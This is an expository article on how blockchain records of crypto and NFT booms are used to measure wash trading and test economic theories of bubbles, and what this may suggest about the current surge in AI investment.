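# What blockchain records of speculative booms can tell us about AI investment

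## What does a blockchain record about a speculative boom, and what does it miss?

Since 2017, crypto assets have gone through several speculative booms, in which prices rose many times over and then lost most of the gain. Much of the trading took place on public blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can read, so these booms left a far fuller public record than those in tulips, railway shares or dot-com stocks. Economists have used this record to measure fake trading, follow individual traders from boom to crash, and test theories of bubbles (roughly, prices supported only by the hope of resale). Their findings may also help judge the surge of investment in artificial intelligence (AI), but they are limited by how complete and accurate the ledgers are.

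### The basic terms, and one sale

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. New entries are added in batches called blocks, and the network's rules make old entries very hard to change. Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, dates from 2009. Ethereum, which hosted most of the trade in digital collectibles, dates from 2015. Information recorded on a blockchain is called on-chain, while information held only in a private company's books is called off-chain.

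A wallet is an address on the blockchain that holds and sends assets, and whoever has its secret key controls it. Anyone can open one without giving a name, and one person may control many. A token is an asset that exists as an entry on the ledger. Ethereum has its own currency, ether, and anyone can create other tokens by writing a smart contract, a program that sits on the blockchain and runs when its conditions are met. Most tokens are interchangeable, like coins, but a non-fungible token, or NFT, is unique and usually points to a digital picture. Buying an NFT does not transfer the picture's copyright, and *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem* (Das, Bose and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is debatable whether the buyer owns the picture.

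Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of smart contracts that take deposits, lend against collateral and swap one token for another, as a bank or an exchange would. DeFi traders often keep their cash in stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a fixed price, usually one US dollar.

In June 2022, someone bought number 9 in an NFT collection named Alpha Shark. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the record of this purchase, obtained from OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace of the boom.

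| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 June 2022, 16:56:53 | Blockchain |
| Item | Alpha Shark, number 9 | Blockchain |
| Seller's wallet (shortened) | 0x9164e3 | Blockchain |
| Buyer's wallet (shortened) | 0x99264d | Blockchain |
| Price | 2.9 ether | Blockchain, from the payment |
| Type of event | Sale | Inferred from the payment |
| Reserved for one buyer? | No | OpenSea |
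| Dollar price of one ether | 1,215.68 | Market price data |

The price was about $3,500. The blockchain also shows that the token was created on 19 December 2021 and transferred two days later to the wallet that sold it in June. *Exploiting Unfair Advantages* (2023), a study of opportunistic NFT trading, lists the general details recorded for any Ethereum transaction, including the block number, the fee, whether the transaction succeeded and its position within the block. Researchers can use the block number and position to put trades in exact order, even when they share a block.

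The log of an NFT transfer records the collection, the token number and the two wallets, but not the price, according to *A Deep Dive into NFT Whales* (2023). Researchers have to find the matching payment, looking first for ether and then for any other token the buyer sent. If they find none, they count the event as a transfer rather than a sale, so a purchase paid for through a bank looks the same as a gift.

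### The episodes

- 2017: token sales, or initial coin offerings, in which new projects raised money by selling their own tokens to the public. At the end of that year all cryptocurrencies together had a market value of $572 billion, according to Hafner (2018), in *Testing for Bubbles in Cryptocurrencies with Time-Varying Volatility*.
- 2020 to 2022: the boom in DeFi and, from early 2021, in NFTs. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of $25.1 billion for NFT trading in 2021.
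- May 2022: the collapse of Terra, a blockchain whose stablecoin lost its link to the dollar. US prosecutors later put investors' losses at more than $40 billion.
- 2024 to 2026: meme coins, which trade on a joke or a celebrity's name, and AI-themed tokens, whose issuers promise such things as AI agents or shared computing power. The coin that Donald Trump launched in January 2025 had a paper value above $10 billion within two days.

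The dollar figures can't be used to rank the episodes because market value and trading volume measure different things. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, even though nobody has tried to sell most of them at that price. Trading volume adds up every sale, including repeat sales of the same item and fake sales.

### What complete records add

Ordinary market data consist of prices and volumes. Brokers and exchanges know who traded but rarely disclose it. A blockchain records the buyer's and seller's wallets for each trade, so a researcher can work out what a wallet paid, how long it held the asset, what it earned and what else it was buying at the time. For example, one collector bought a work titled *VR.Girl* for $1,500 in December 2019 and sold it for $297,100 in May 2021. Huang and Goetzmann (2023) report this sale in *Selection-Neglect in the NFT Bubble*,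 their study of SuperRare, a curated marketplace for digital art. Their data cover 35,211 works, 2,018 artists and 5,510 investors from April 2018 to June 2022.

A wallet keeps the same address everywhere on a blockchain, so the record also links its transactions in different assets. Chen and colleagues collected 3.8 million sales in 285 NFT collections, along with other payments the same wallets had made. They could then check whether a seller had sent the buyer money just before a sale, which a price series can't show.

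The SuperRare data also include the bids that owners turned down and the asking prices that nobody met, which few markets record. Completed sales alone are a biased sample, because owners facing a loss tend to hold out, and the fall in value of their unsold works never enters the average. Huang and Goetzmann estimated a value for each unsold work in each month by taking the midpoint between the latest bid and the latest ask, or by using whichever one existed. When they added these estimates to the sales, the peak of their price index dropped from about 46,000 to about 6,600. The correction is rough, since a lone ask probably overstates a work's value and a lone bid understates it, but error is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

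But most NFT bids never reached a blockchain. Every on-chain action requires a fee, so OpenSea kept its bids in a private database, while SuperRare and a few others kept theirs on-chain. In Das and colleagues' data, OpenSea had about forty times SuperRare's trading volume. *A Framework for Single-Item NFT Auction Mechanism Design* (2022) also describes the great majority of NFT auctions as off-chain, with only the final settlement recorded on the blockchain. Results that depend on refused bids therefore come from a small market in curated art and may not hold for the mass-produced collectible series that made up much of the boom.

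Goetzmann, Huang and Nozari (2026), in *Non-Fungible Tokens as Investment*, call NFTs "an extraordinary real-time laboratory for bubble economics", but they found an unusual market. Even on the most active platforms, owners could not count on finding a buyer. Returns were extremely lopsided, and a handful of trades drove the performance of the whole market. They conclude that success took an almost perfect combination of timing, liquidity and luck. Even a complete record of such a market therefore contains few sales per item, and any list of its most profitable wallets will include many that were merely lucky.

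### What economists could already see

*How Bubbles Are Blown* (2023), a blog post on NFT research, overstates the case when it calls the blockchain record "an unrivalled dataset" for the inner workings of a bubble. *The Chinese Warrants Bubble* (Xiong and Yu, 2009) had already made much the same claim about an episode from 2005 to 2008. A put warrant gives its holder the right to sell a share at a set price. After a boom in Chinese stocks, more than a dozen of these warrants were almost certain to expire worthless, yet investors traded them frantically at substantial prices.

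*The Chinese Warrants Bubble* (Pearson, Yang and Zhang, 2019) uses a Chinese securities firm's records of 5.7 million warrant trades by 81,811 investors. Customers had to show a national identity card to open an account and were limited to one each. Some got around the limit by borrowing friends' cards, but the firm's internal codes let the researchers link those accounts. The records also showed customers' other holdings. At most 1.26% of warrant holders owned the underlying share at the same time, which almost rules out the possibility that people bought warrants to insure their shares. *Winners, Losers, and Regulators in a Derivatives Market Bubble* (Li, Subrahmanyam and Yang, 2021) uses brokerage data on the same bubble to distinguish persistent winners, who behaved much like professional dealers, from unskilled investors who chased rising prices and lost money.

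Some older datasets also covered more than one firm's customers. *Wealth redistribution in bubbles and crashes* (An, Lou and Shi, 2022) studied the Chinese stock boom and crash of 2014–15 using daily administrative data on every investor on the Shanghai exchange, some 40 million accounts. The top 0.5% of households gained 250 billion yuan through active trading, and the bottom 85% lost as much. These amounts were about 30% of each group's initial shareholdings.

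Another advantage of the warrants over NFTs is that anyone could calculate that they were worth close to nothing, so there is little room to dispute that the price was wrong. An NFT pays no income either, but its owner may enjoy it, and nobody can say what that enjoyment is worth. The main advantage of blockchain data is that anyone can download them, rerun a study and look for mistakes, whereas brokerage records require a firm's permission and usually stay with the team that got it. Blockchain data also span different marketplaces and kinds of asset, but the Chinese data have better information about traders' identities and financial means.

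### What the ledgers leave out

A centralized exchange, such as Binance or Coinbase, holds its customers' coins in its own wallets. When one customer sells to another, the exchange records the trade in its private books, and only deposits and withdrawals reach the blockchain. In 2023 and 2024, about five times as much bitcoin by value changed hands off-chain as on-chain, so a study of on-chain bitcoin transfers misses most of the trading that sets the price. It probably also underrepresents beginners, since opening an exchange account is the easiest way to start trading.

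Researchers can partly separate speculation from use by tracking transfers to and from exchanges. In *Does what happens on-chain stays on-chain?*, Benedetti and Rodríguez-Garnica (2025) examined 180 million transfers of 512 tokens and identified those involving any of 2,320 known exchange wallets. Prices tended to fall when more tokens flowed into exchanges than out, which they interpreted as a sign that holders were preparing to sell. They counted all other transfers as use between peers, so they would mistake speculation for use if an exchange wallet was missing from their list.

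Exchanges also distort the record of who owns bitcoins. In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, Makarov and Schoar (2022) found that exchanges and other intermediaries held 5.5 million bitcoins by the end of 2020, about a third of those in circulation. A naive reader of the ledger would think each big exchange wallet belonged to one very rich person. Raw volume is even more misleading. Makarov and Schoar attribute 90% of it to the way Bitcoin's software works and to owners who pass coins through long chains of their own wallets to make them hard to trace.

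This is less of a problem for NFTs because most sales settle on-chain, but some of the most famous ones did not. Das and colleagues found a token transfer but no payment on-chain for the most expensive of these, a work by the artist Beeple that reportedly sold for $69.3 million. Another Beeple work, reportedly sold for $6.6 million, left no on-chain record of a sale because the marketplace held the token in its own wallet throughout. An index built only from on-chain payments would leave out the sales that drew the public in.

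It is also hard to tell who owns a Bitcoin address, and some owners control tens of millions of them. Researchers usually assume that addresses which pay together in one transaction have the same owner, since the payer needs all their keys. Makarov and Schoar start from this rule, but a careful owner can defeat it by never combining two addresses. The choice of rule also changes the results. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) uses a more elaborate rule and reports 13.8% more bitcoin flowing to exchanges from darknet markets, which are hidden websites that sell illegal goods.

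Failing to link wallets that belong to the same person mostly biases studies of booms toward counting too many investors. An experienced investor who opens a new wallet looks like a newcomer, which makes enthusiasm seem to have spread faster than it did. Someone who sells to himself looks like two people agreeing on a price. A trader with a gain in one wallet and an equal loss in another looks like a winner and a loser, although he broke even.

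A blockchain doesn't record wealth held elsewhere. A wallet that lost $50,000 may belong to a millionaire or to someone who borrowed the money, and the loss would affect them very differently. The owner may even have made money overall by betting against ether on an exchange. A study that treats a wallet as all of a person's wealth will therefore misjudge how much risk people took and how badly a crash hurt them. The Shanghai data had a milder form of this problem because they included wealth in shares but not houses or savings.

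A blockchain doesn't record motives or beliefs, so researchers have to infer them from behavior. Huang and Goetzmann count a purchase as speculative if the buyer sells or lists the work within a month. The rule is sensible, but it includes collectors who sell because they suddenly need cash and misses speculators who wait longer. Huang and Goetzmann also treat the ratio of asking price to purchase price as a sign of the return an owner hopes for. But in one of their examples, an owner bought a work for 0.25 ether and then listed it for 69, and it is hard to believe that the owner expected to get 276 times the purchase price. Taking such asking prices literally would make the market look more optimistic than it was.

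An accurate blockchain entry can still mislead. *How Bubbles Are Blown* describes an NFT that sold for 124,457 ether, or $532 million. The buyer had borrowed the money, the seller immediately sent it back, the buyer repaid the loans, and the token returned to its original wallet. Every step is recorded on-chain, but a price index that counted it as an ordinary sale would show a record high.

### Why look here for help with AI?

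A forecaster of AI investment has much less data than a blockchain provides. The terms on which AI companies rent computing capacity, the side agreements between chip suppliers and their customers, and the prices at which early shareholders sell are mostly in private contracts, which outsiders see in part or not at all. A private company's valuation rests on the few share sales that occur, and Huang and Goetzmann name venture capital among the markets where relying on completed sales can mislead. They could measure the error in the NFT market because they could also see the unsold works, but hardly anyone can do this for private shares. Findings from crypto are a reason to look for the same mechanisms in AI deals, but they are not evidence that those mechanisms are there. They also don't show what price level AI investments will reach or when a crash might come, because a data center can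 earn money from its customers and a digital picture mostly cannot.

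## What would each theory of bubbles lead us to find in the records?

Most economic theories of bubbles can explain why a price climbs steeply and then collapses, so a price chart can't settle which theory is right. The theories differ more over who buys and sells during the boom, who borrows, and what starts the crash, and wallet records contain evidence on much of this.

### Defining a bubble

Write an asset's price as

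P = F + B

where F is fundamental value (what the asset is worth for the income or use it will yield) and B is the bubble, the extra amount that buyers pay in the hope of resale. Suppose investors require a return of r a year. A buyer will receive next year's income and can then sell at next year's price, so today's price must equal the expected sum of the two, divided by 1 + r. F obeys the same rule, because it is the discounted value of all future income. Subtracting one from the other leaves a condition on the bubble:

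B today = (expected B next year) / (1 + r)

The owner must therefore expect B, the excess over fundamental value, to grow at the required rate of return, r. If r is 5%, a buyer will pay $10 above fundamental value only if he expects that excess to average $10.50 next year. He can expect this even if he fears a crash. Bellavita, in *Speculative Bubble*, describes a version by Blanchard and Watson in which the bubble may burst in any period. The more likely it is to burst, the faster it must grow while it lasts. If it has a 90% chance of surviving the year, the $10 excess must grow by about 16.7%, to $11.67, if it survives, since 0.9 × $11.67 is about $10.50.

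The condition concerns what owners expect, and they may be wrong. The theories differ mainly in why anyone would expect B to keep growing.

Charles Kindleberger, a historian of financial crises, defined a bubble without using F, as "an upward price movement over an extended range that then implodes". *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Xiong, 2013) adopts this definition for historical episodes. The definition is easy to apply, but it also covers sound investments that later met with bad luck.

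### Why a price test is also a test of F

Nobody observes B directly. Researchers estimate F and subtract it from the price, so any error in F produces an equal and opposite error in B. The economist Eugene Fama argued more generally that every test of whether a market prices assets correctly also tests the researcher's model of the correct price. Wang and Chen (2026) apply this point to AI in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*. If an AI stock looks too expensive, the market may have mispriced it, or the analyst may have left out growth opportunities or misjudged the risk.

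The mistake can be large even when the analyst's forecast is right on average. With a required return of 10%, a share whose dividend grows by 5% a year forever is worth 20 times next year's dividend. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth 12.5 times the dividend at 2% growth and 50 times at 8%, or about 31 times on average. An analyst who used only the average growth rate would value the share at 20 times the dividend and mistake the higher price for a bubble. As Xiong recounts, Pástor and Veronesi argued in 2006 that this kind of uncertainty could explain the high prices of internet firms.

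A few cases avoid the problem. One of the Chinese put warrants traded above its strike price, which was the most it could ever pay, so no estimate of F could justify what buyers paid. In another case, the American company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld organizers, in early 2000 and kept the rest. The stock market then valued 3Com's remaining Palm shares at $23 billion more than the whole of 3Com, so the two companies' share prices were inconsistent whatever Palm was worth.

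The test is easier in one respect for assets without income, because there are no dividends to forecast. If an owner gets nothing from a token except the chance to sell it, F is zero and the whole price is bubble. But it is hard to show that a token has no other value, because collectors may enjoy their NFTs, and holders of other tokens may be able to use them to pay for a service that does not exist yet. The size of B is therefore a matter of judgment for most crypto assets, and researchers learn more by testing what the theories imply about trading.

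### Buying in order to resell

In the theory of rational bubbles, all investors are alike and correctly informed, and they hold an overpriced asset because B grows fast enough to pay them for the risk. B can't be negative, since an owner can always abandon the asset, so if it has any chance of being positive later, it must be positive now. Any bubble must therefore have existed since the asset's first day. A bubble also can't exist in an asset with a known final date. Nobody will pay for the chance of resale on the last day, so nobody will pay for it the day before, and so on back to the present.

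*Extrapolation and Bubbles* (Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2016) adds that identical investors have no reason to trade with one another, although real bubbles feature very heavy trading. This theory therefore fails to explain the Chinese warrants on two counts, their expiry date and their heavy trading. NFTs have no expiry date, but the theory still doesn't explain why people traded them.

One theory attributes bubbles to disagreement among investors. In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (1978), Harrison and Kreps showed that an investor may pay more for an asset than he would if he had to keep it forever, because he may later be able to sell it to someone who values it more. The argument depends on obstacles to short selling, which means borrowing an asset and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less.

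Suppose an asset will pay either 100 or 0, and at first everyone values it at 50. A signal arrives, equally likely to be good or bad. Group A takes it seriously and revises its valuation to 70 if the signal is good or 30 if it is bad. Group B thinks the signal is uninformative and stays at 50. The interest rate is zero, nobody can sell short, and each group has enough cash and enough competing members to bid the price up to its valuation.

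| | Group A's valuation | Group B's valuation | Price | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the good signal | 70 | 50 | 70 | A |
| After the bad signal | 30 | 50 | 50 | B |
| Today | 50 | 50 | 60 | Either |

Today's price is 60, the average of 70 and 50. A member of A expects the asset to be worth 70 to him after good news and knows he can sell it to B for 50 after bad news. A member of B expects to sell it to A for 70 after good news and to keep it after bad news, when it will be worth 50 to him. Both will pay 60, although either would pay only 50 if he had to hold the asset to the end. The extra 10 is the value of the right to resell.

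Nobody in this example is too optimistic on average, since A's later valuations also average 50. If short selling pulled the later price to the midpoint between the two groups' valuations, that price would be 60 or 40, and today's price would fall to 50. Xiong gives a longer example with the same logic, in which the price is $57.50 even though both investors value the asset at $50.

Scheinkman and Xiong (2004) describe a richer model in which two groups each trust a different signal too much. Every buyer acquires a new right to resell, so even small disagreements can add up to a large bubble if they recur often. The more the groups' opinions fluctuate, the more they trade and the larger the bubble becomes. According to Xiong, a transaction tax would cut trading sharply but leave most of the bubble in place, because owners would wait for a wider gap in opinion before selling. High fees on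 a blockchain would therefore not rule out this kind of bubble.

The assumption that short selling is limited fits NFTs unusually well. *NFT Bubbles* (Barbon and Ranaldo, 2023) explains that a short seller would have to return the exact token he borrowed, and its new owner could demand almost any price for it. The assumption fits bitcoin and ether less well, because traders can bet against them on exchanges.

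The size of a bubble also depends on the float, the share of an asset's supply that is free to trade. A few enthusiasts can absorb a small float, but a large one must also be sold to people who are less keen. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, show that the bubble, turnover and volatility all shrink as the float grows, and that prices drop when insiders become free to sell. Many insiders at internet firms became free to sell in early 2000, about when internet stocks began to fall. Palm had a tiny float, and its shares were hard to borrow. Short sales of Palm rose from under 20% of the float in March 2000 to 150% in July, which is possible because several people can borrow the same share in turn. Over those months, the contradiction with 3Com's price disappeared. Where a smart contract locks up insiders' tokens until a set date, researchers can see both the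 date and the sales that follow.

### Chasing past gains

Barberis and colleagues start from extrapolation, which means expecting prices to go on rising because they have risen. The extrapolators in their model weigh two signals. The growth signal, G, is an average of past price changes in which recent ones count most. The value signal, V, is negative when the asset is overpriced. Leaving aside the ban on short selling, an extrapolator's demand is

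demand = w × V + (1 − w) × G

where w averages about 0.1 and wavers a little, at random and separately for each investor. Fundamental traders, the other group in the market, look only at V.

A run of good news starts the bubble. The price rises, G rises with it, and extrapolators buy until the fundamental traders have sold everything. After that, the extrapolators trade among themselves. V is now strongly negative and G strongly positive, so a slight change in w has a big effect on demand. If the gap between the signals is a hundred times its usual width, the same change in w moves a hundred times as many shares. Once the good news stops, prices rise more slowly, G falls and the extrapolators begin to sell, so prices can crash without bad news. The fundamental traders return when prices have fallen far enough.

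This model implies that trading volume should follow past returns. In four booms, Barberis and colleagues found that volume correlated with the previous year's return at 0.59 for US utility shares around 1929, 0.73 for internet stocks, 0.83 for an oil fund and 0.96 for US houses. In the two years after each episode, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.20. The correlation was close to zero when they simulated Scheinkman and Xiong's model, so this test can distinguish the two theories, even though both involve heavy trading. However, four famous episodes are a small, hand-picked sample, and the model does not fully explain why internet stocks' turnover peaked in April 1999, most of a year before their prices did.

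Newcomers should also buy in large numbers as prices rise. The number of mutual funds holding Yahoo! rose from 48 in December 1997 to 171 a year later and 759 a year after that. Funds that were new to internet stocks increasingly held other recent winners too, which suggests they were chasing returns in general and had no special knowledge of the internet.

### Knowing that the price is too high

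In the extrapolation model, fundamental traders sell early and miss most of the boom. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why well-informed traders might stay in. The price rises above fundamental value at some unknown moment, and informed traders discover this one after another. None of them knows whether he found out early or late. The bubble bursts only when enough of them have sold, and anyone who sells much sooner misses the gains before the crash.

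So each trader waits as long as the risk seems worth taking. If the asset is gaining 2% a month more than a safe investment and a crash would cut its price by 40%, staying in pays as long as the chance of a crash in the next month is below about 5%. The bubble can therefore keep growing after every informed trader knows about it. It eventually bursts when enough of them sell, or when a sharp fall in the price or a public event, even a trivial one, leads them to sell together.

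Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed a large hedge fund for George Soros, knew that technology stocks were overvalued but kept them into 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said afterward. The rival Tiger fund refused to buy such stocks and closed after its returns fell behind. Skilled investors' purchases are therefore weak evidence that a price is sound. This theory also requires buyers for the informed traders' stocks. Those buyers could be extrapolators, so both theories may be true of the same boom.

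### Buying with borrowed money

The economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger both thought that credit makes optimism dangerous. Minsky argued that optimism leads banks to lend too much, which feeds speculation and slowly brings on a crisis. Kindleberger emphasized the late stages of a boom, when managers promise more than their firms can deliver and invest and borrow too much.

Xiong illustrates the mechanism with an example based on John Geanakoplos's work. An asset moves up or down twice and then pays $100, $50 or $0. Optimists think each move has an 80% chance of being up, so they value the asset at $80. Everyone else thinks the chance is 50% and values the asset at $50. The optimists have only $40 in cash, but they can borrow $25 against the asset, because lenders would still value it at $25 after one bad move, so they pay $65. If the first move is down, repaying the loan takes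 everything the optimists have, so they drop out of the market and the price falls to $25.

Both groups' valuations have halved, from 80 to 40 and from 50 to 25, but the price has fallen by 62%. The loan caused the rest of the fall. Investors who kept cash can now buy cheaply, so waiting may be the more skillful strategy.

The first losses from a credit bubble may be small compared with the total damage. Brunnermeier notes in lecture slides that subprime borrowing made up only 4% of the US mortgage market, and that credit bubbles do extra harm because they weaken lenders. Credit bubbles may also attract less attention while they grow. A debt can pay no more than its face value, so even very optimistic investors agree about what it is worth and have little reason to trade it. A stablecoin resembles debt in this way, so calm trading in one would not show that it was safe.

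### Learning what a new technology is worth

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) offers an explanation of bubbles in which investors make no mistakes. A new technology starts on a small scale, where its failure would hurt few people, so investors demand little extra return for the risk. Good news raises expected profits and share prices, but it also makes adoption across the whole economy more likely, which would expose everyone to the technology's risks. Investors then demand a higher return, which lowers prices even though the technology has succeeded.

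The result looks like a bubble afterward, but nobody could have predicted it. Part of the pattern comes from hindsight, because historians study the technologies that succeeded, while investors at the time did not know which ones would. Pástor and Veronesi report signs of rising risk in US railroad shares in the 1850s and later in internet shares. The Nasdaq's sensitivity to the overall market doubled between 1997 and 2002.

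Gutierrez and Ready (2026) raise a serious objection in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. When they reran the model with its standard settings, prices fell before adoption only if the economy had to decide on one fixed date whether to adopt. Near that date, a little good news can change the outcome from never adopting to adopting immediately, so the risk jumps. If adoption can happen at any time, good news only brings it a little closer, and prices rise steadily. The theory also implies that prices should start to fall while profits are still improving. But internet firms' profitability fell along with their share prices, and the profitability and prices of AI stocks rose together between October 2022 and December 2025. This counts against one explanation that involves no mistakes, but not against all of them, because the effect of uncertain growth on F does not depend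 on when adoption happens.

Carlota Perez gives speculation a larger role in technological revolutions. She describes an installation phase, when exuberant investors pour money into new infrastructure, followed by a deployment phase, when productivity gains spread. On this view, a technology can transform the economy even if its early investors paid too much.

### What on-chain records can test

In the table, ✓ marks predictions we can test with on-chain data, ✗ marks those we can't, and a dash means the theory makes no clear prediction.

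| Theory | Turnover | New entrants | Skilled investors | Borrowing | Trigger of the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bubble | None, as all investors are alike ✓ | – | – | – | Chance ✗ |
| Disagreement without short selling | High when opinions fluctuate, lower with a large float ✓ | – | The less optimistic sell out ✓ | – | Opinions converge ✗ or the float grows ✓ |
| Extrapolation | Rises after prices rise ✓ | Flood in after gains ✓ | Sell early, return after the fall ✓ | – | Good news stops ✗ and price growth slows ✓ |
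| Riding the bubble | – | – | Stay in ✓ although they know ✗, then sell at different times ✓ | – | Enough informed traders sell ✓, perhaps after minor news |
| Credit cycle | Can be low if the asset resembles debt ✓ | – | Keep cash for forced sales ✓ | Rises with collateral prices: ✓ in DeFi, ✗ for private loans | A loss that forces borrowers to sell ✓ |
| Learning about a technology | None, as all investors are alike ✓ | – | – | – | Wide adoption raises the required return ✗ |

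The timing of trades is the most useful evidence because it distinguishes between theories that fit the same price chart. Researchers can check whether newcomers arrived after prices had risen and whether successful wallets left before the peak (see "How did enthusiasm spread, and who profited from it?"). They can also follow loans and withdrawals as a scheme collapses (see "How did Terra pay for its growth, and who escaped its collapse?") and trace how rising collateral values supported new lending (see "How did prices come to support themselves?"). Forecasting is a stricter test, since a theory fitted to past crashes may fail on the next one (see "Can a crash be forecast from these records?").

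Beliefs are much harder to infer from the records. Someone who buys after a price rise may expect the price to keep rising just because it has risen, or may have learned something that justifies both the rise and the purchase. Comparing wallets helps because two owners can see the same public news but have had very different trading results. If the owner with larger gains then buys more, the news alone is a poor explanation, although that owner also has more money to spend.

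The theory that investors are learning about future profits is the hardest to test with blockchain records. An NFT has no profits to learn about, and the ledger contains no forecasts of what a technology will earn. To judge whether AI investors are responding sensibly to evidence, a researcher needs company accounts, adoption data and records of what people expected at the time.

Turnover appears in most rows of the table and is the easiest figure to fake. The disagreement and extrapolation theories both predict a burst of trading at high prices, but a trader can produce one by selling to himself, without any disagreement or enthusiasm.

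## How much of the trading was fake?

In a wash trade, the buyer and seller are the same party or are colluding, so no risk changes hands. Whether risk changes hands also matters when AI suppliers finance their customers (see "How is the AI build-out paid for, and do its circular deals resemble wash trading?"). The United States has prohibited wash trading since 1936, but on a blockchain anyone can do it by opening a second wallet. On NFT marketplaces that paid people to trade, wash trades made up most of the value traded. On OpenSea, which didn't pay people to trade, estimates range from 0.5% to about 25%, and the higher estimates rest on weaker evidence.

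### How researchers find wash trades on a blockchain

The most obvious kind of fake trade is a self-trade, in which one wallet is both buyer and seller. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021) found almost 87,000 self-trades among 8.9 million trades on IDEX and EtherDelta, two early exchanges that settled trades on Ethereum. An exchange can easily block self-trades, so a more careful wash trader uses several wallets.

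To find fake trades, researchers draw a graph in which each wallet is a point and each sale is an arrow from seller to buyer. If A sells to B, B sells to C and C sells back to A, the arrows form a closed loop. Victor and Weintraud searched for groups of wallets in which you can follow the arrows from any wallet to any other. Loops also arise by chance, so they kept only groups that appeared at least 100 times.

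Victor and Weintraud then checked whether the trades had changed what anyone owned. Suppose A sells 100 tokens to B, who sells 40 back to A and 60 to C, and C sells those 60 to A. All three end up with as many tokens as they started with, but the exchange has recorded 260 tokens of trading. They looked for sets of trades like this within an hour, a day and a week. They let each wallet's final position differ from its starting one by up to 1% of the average trade, because fees reduce the amounts and some traders vary them to avoid notice.

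Two wallets can also share an owner without ever trading in a loop, so two studies looked at where the money came from. *Can AI Detect Wash Trading?* (Hemenway Falk, Tsoukalas and Zhang, 2025) flagged an NFT sale if a third wallet had sent ether to both the buyer and the seller. *Beyond the Surface* (Tošić, Hrovatin and Vičič, 2023) followed longer chains of ether payments between the owners of seven NFT collections. Both studies left out the wallets of known exchanges, since two strangers may have withdrawn money from the same exchange.

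Chen and colleagues looked for sellers who sent ether to their buyers within 20 minutes of the sale. In August 2021, the owner of an NFT called Chibi Dino 5723 sent another wallet 0.94 ether in four payments. Four minutes after the last payment, that wallet bid 0.1 ether for the NFT, and two minutes later the owner accepted.

These tests are more reliable for NFTs than for interchangeable tokens. An honest dealer may sell bitcoin to someone and buy some back a minute later, but collectors rarely buy the same picture back from the person they just sold it to. A shared source of money is weaker evidence than a loop. Someone may have sent ether to two friends who later traded honestly, and if the list of excluded wallets misses one that belongs to an exchange, the test could link thousands of strangers.

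### When only prices and sizes are public

Centralized exchanges keep traders' identities private, so in *Crypto Wash Trading* (2023), Cong, Li and colleagues looked for signs that a program had made up the numbers. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. People also like round trade sizes, and very large trades usually become rarer at a steady rate as their size increases. Randomly generated trades tend to break these patterns.

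The researchers estimated the amount of fake trading by comparing trade sizes on unregulated exchanges with those on regulated ones. Suppose regulated exchanges have $2 of trading in unrounded sizes for every $1 in round sizes, and an unregulated exchange has $10 for every $1. The extra $8 would count as fake, or 73% of the exchange's $11. The actual calculation applies the same idea using a regression. On unregulated exchanges, fake trades averaged over 70% of reported volume. Later papers often quote this as "up to 70%", which turns an average into a maximum.

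The method assumes that customers of unregulated exchanges would otherwise trade like everyone else. Cong and colleagues argue that unusual trading strategies or differences between exchanges are unlikely to explain their result, but they could not check it trade by trade. Some of the trades may never have happened, because an exchange can add entries to its private books.

Leaked records from Mt. Gox, a defunct bitcoin exchange, identified the accounts on both sides of trades, so researchers could check the statistical tests for wash trading. *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading* (2024), by Aloosh and Li, found Benford's law and the clustering of trade sizes useful, but the test based on very large trades gave results in the wrong direction. Hemenway Falk and colleagues tested the rounding method. It estimated wash trading at 47% of value on average on NFT marketplaces, where wallet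 records showed 60%, and at 3% for Mt. Gox, where the leaked records showed 34%. The 70% figure therefore has a wide margin of error, though the method underestimated wash trading in both cases.

### The estimates

Studies that used strict criteria, mostly on popular NFT collections, found little wash trading. Liu, Piccoli and colleagues (2023), in *NFT Wash Trading Detection*, counted a sale only if the selling wallet bought the token back within 30 days. *NFT Wash Trading* (2022), by von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues, looked for closed loops of trades and for tokens that passed quickly through a series of wallets at nearly the same price. Oh (2023), in *Market Manipulation in NFT Markets*, counted self-trades, repurchases within a week and loops of three wallets.

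Studies of whole marketplaces found far more wash trading. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) searched 25 million transactions for loops and repeated trades among small groups. *Unveiling the Paradox of NFT Prosperity* (Huang, Xia and colleagues) collected 97.9 million trades and attributed more than $24 billion of volume to at least 826 wash-trading bots. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) confirmed 12,413 cases of wash trading, and 97% of the money in them moved through one marketplace, LooksRare.

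| Study | Data | Share of trades | Share or amount of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7 NFT collections | 0.14% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 285 NFT collections, to June 2022 | 0.14% | 0.12% ($8.9 million) |
| Oh | 558 NFT collections, 2021–23 | 0.3% | $422 million |
| *NFT Wash Trading* | 52 NFT collections, to November 2021 | 2.0% | – |
| Victor and Weintraud | IDEX; EtherDelta, 2017–20 | 4.0%; 1.3% | $159 million in all |
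| Das and colleagues | Most NFT marketplaces, to 2021 | – | $96.9 million |
| Tošić and colleagues | 7 NFT collections, to 2022 | – | Up to 25%; 93% for the Meebits collection |
| *A Game of NFTs* | Several NFT marketplaces | – | $3.4 billion |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 NFT marketplaces, to August 2023 | – | Over 23% ($24 billion) |
| Niu and colleagues | LooksRare; X2Y2 | 22.1%; 20.6% | 94.5%; 84.2% |
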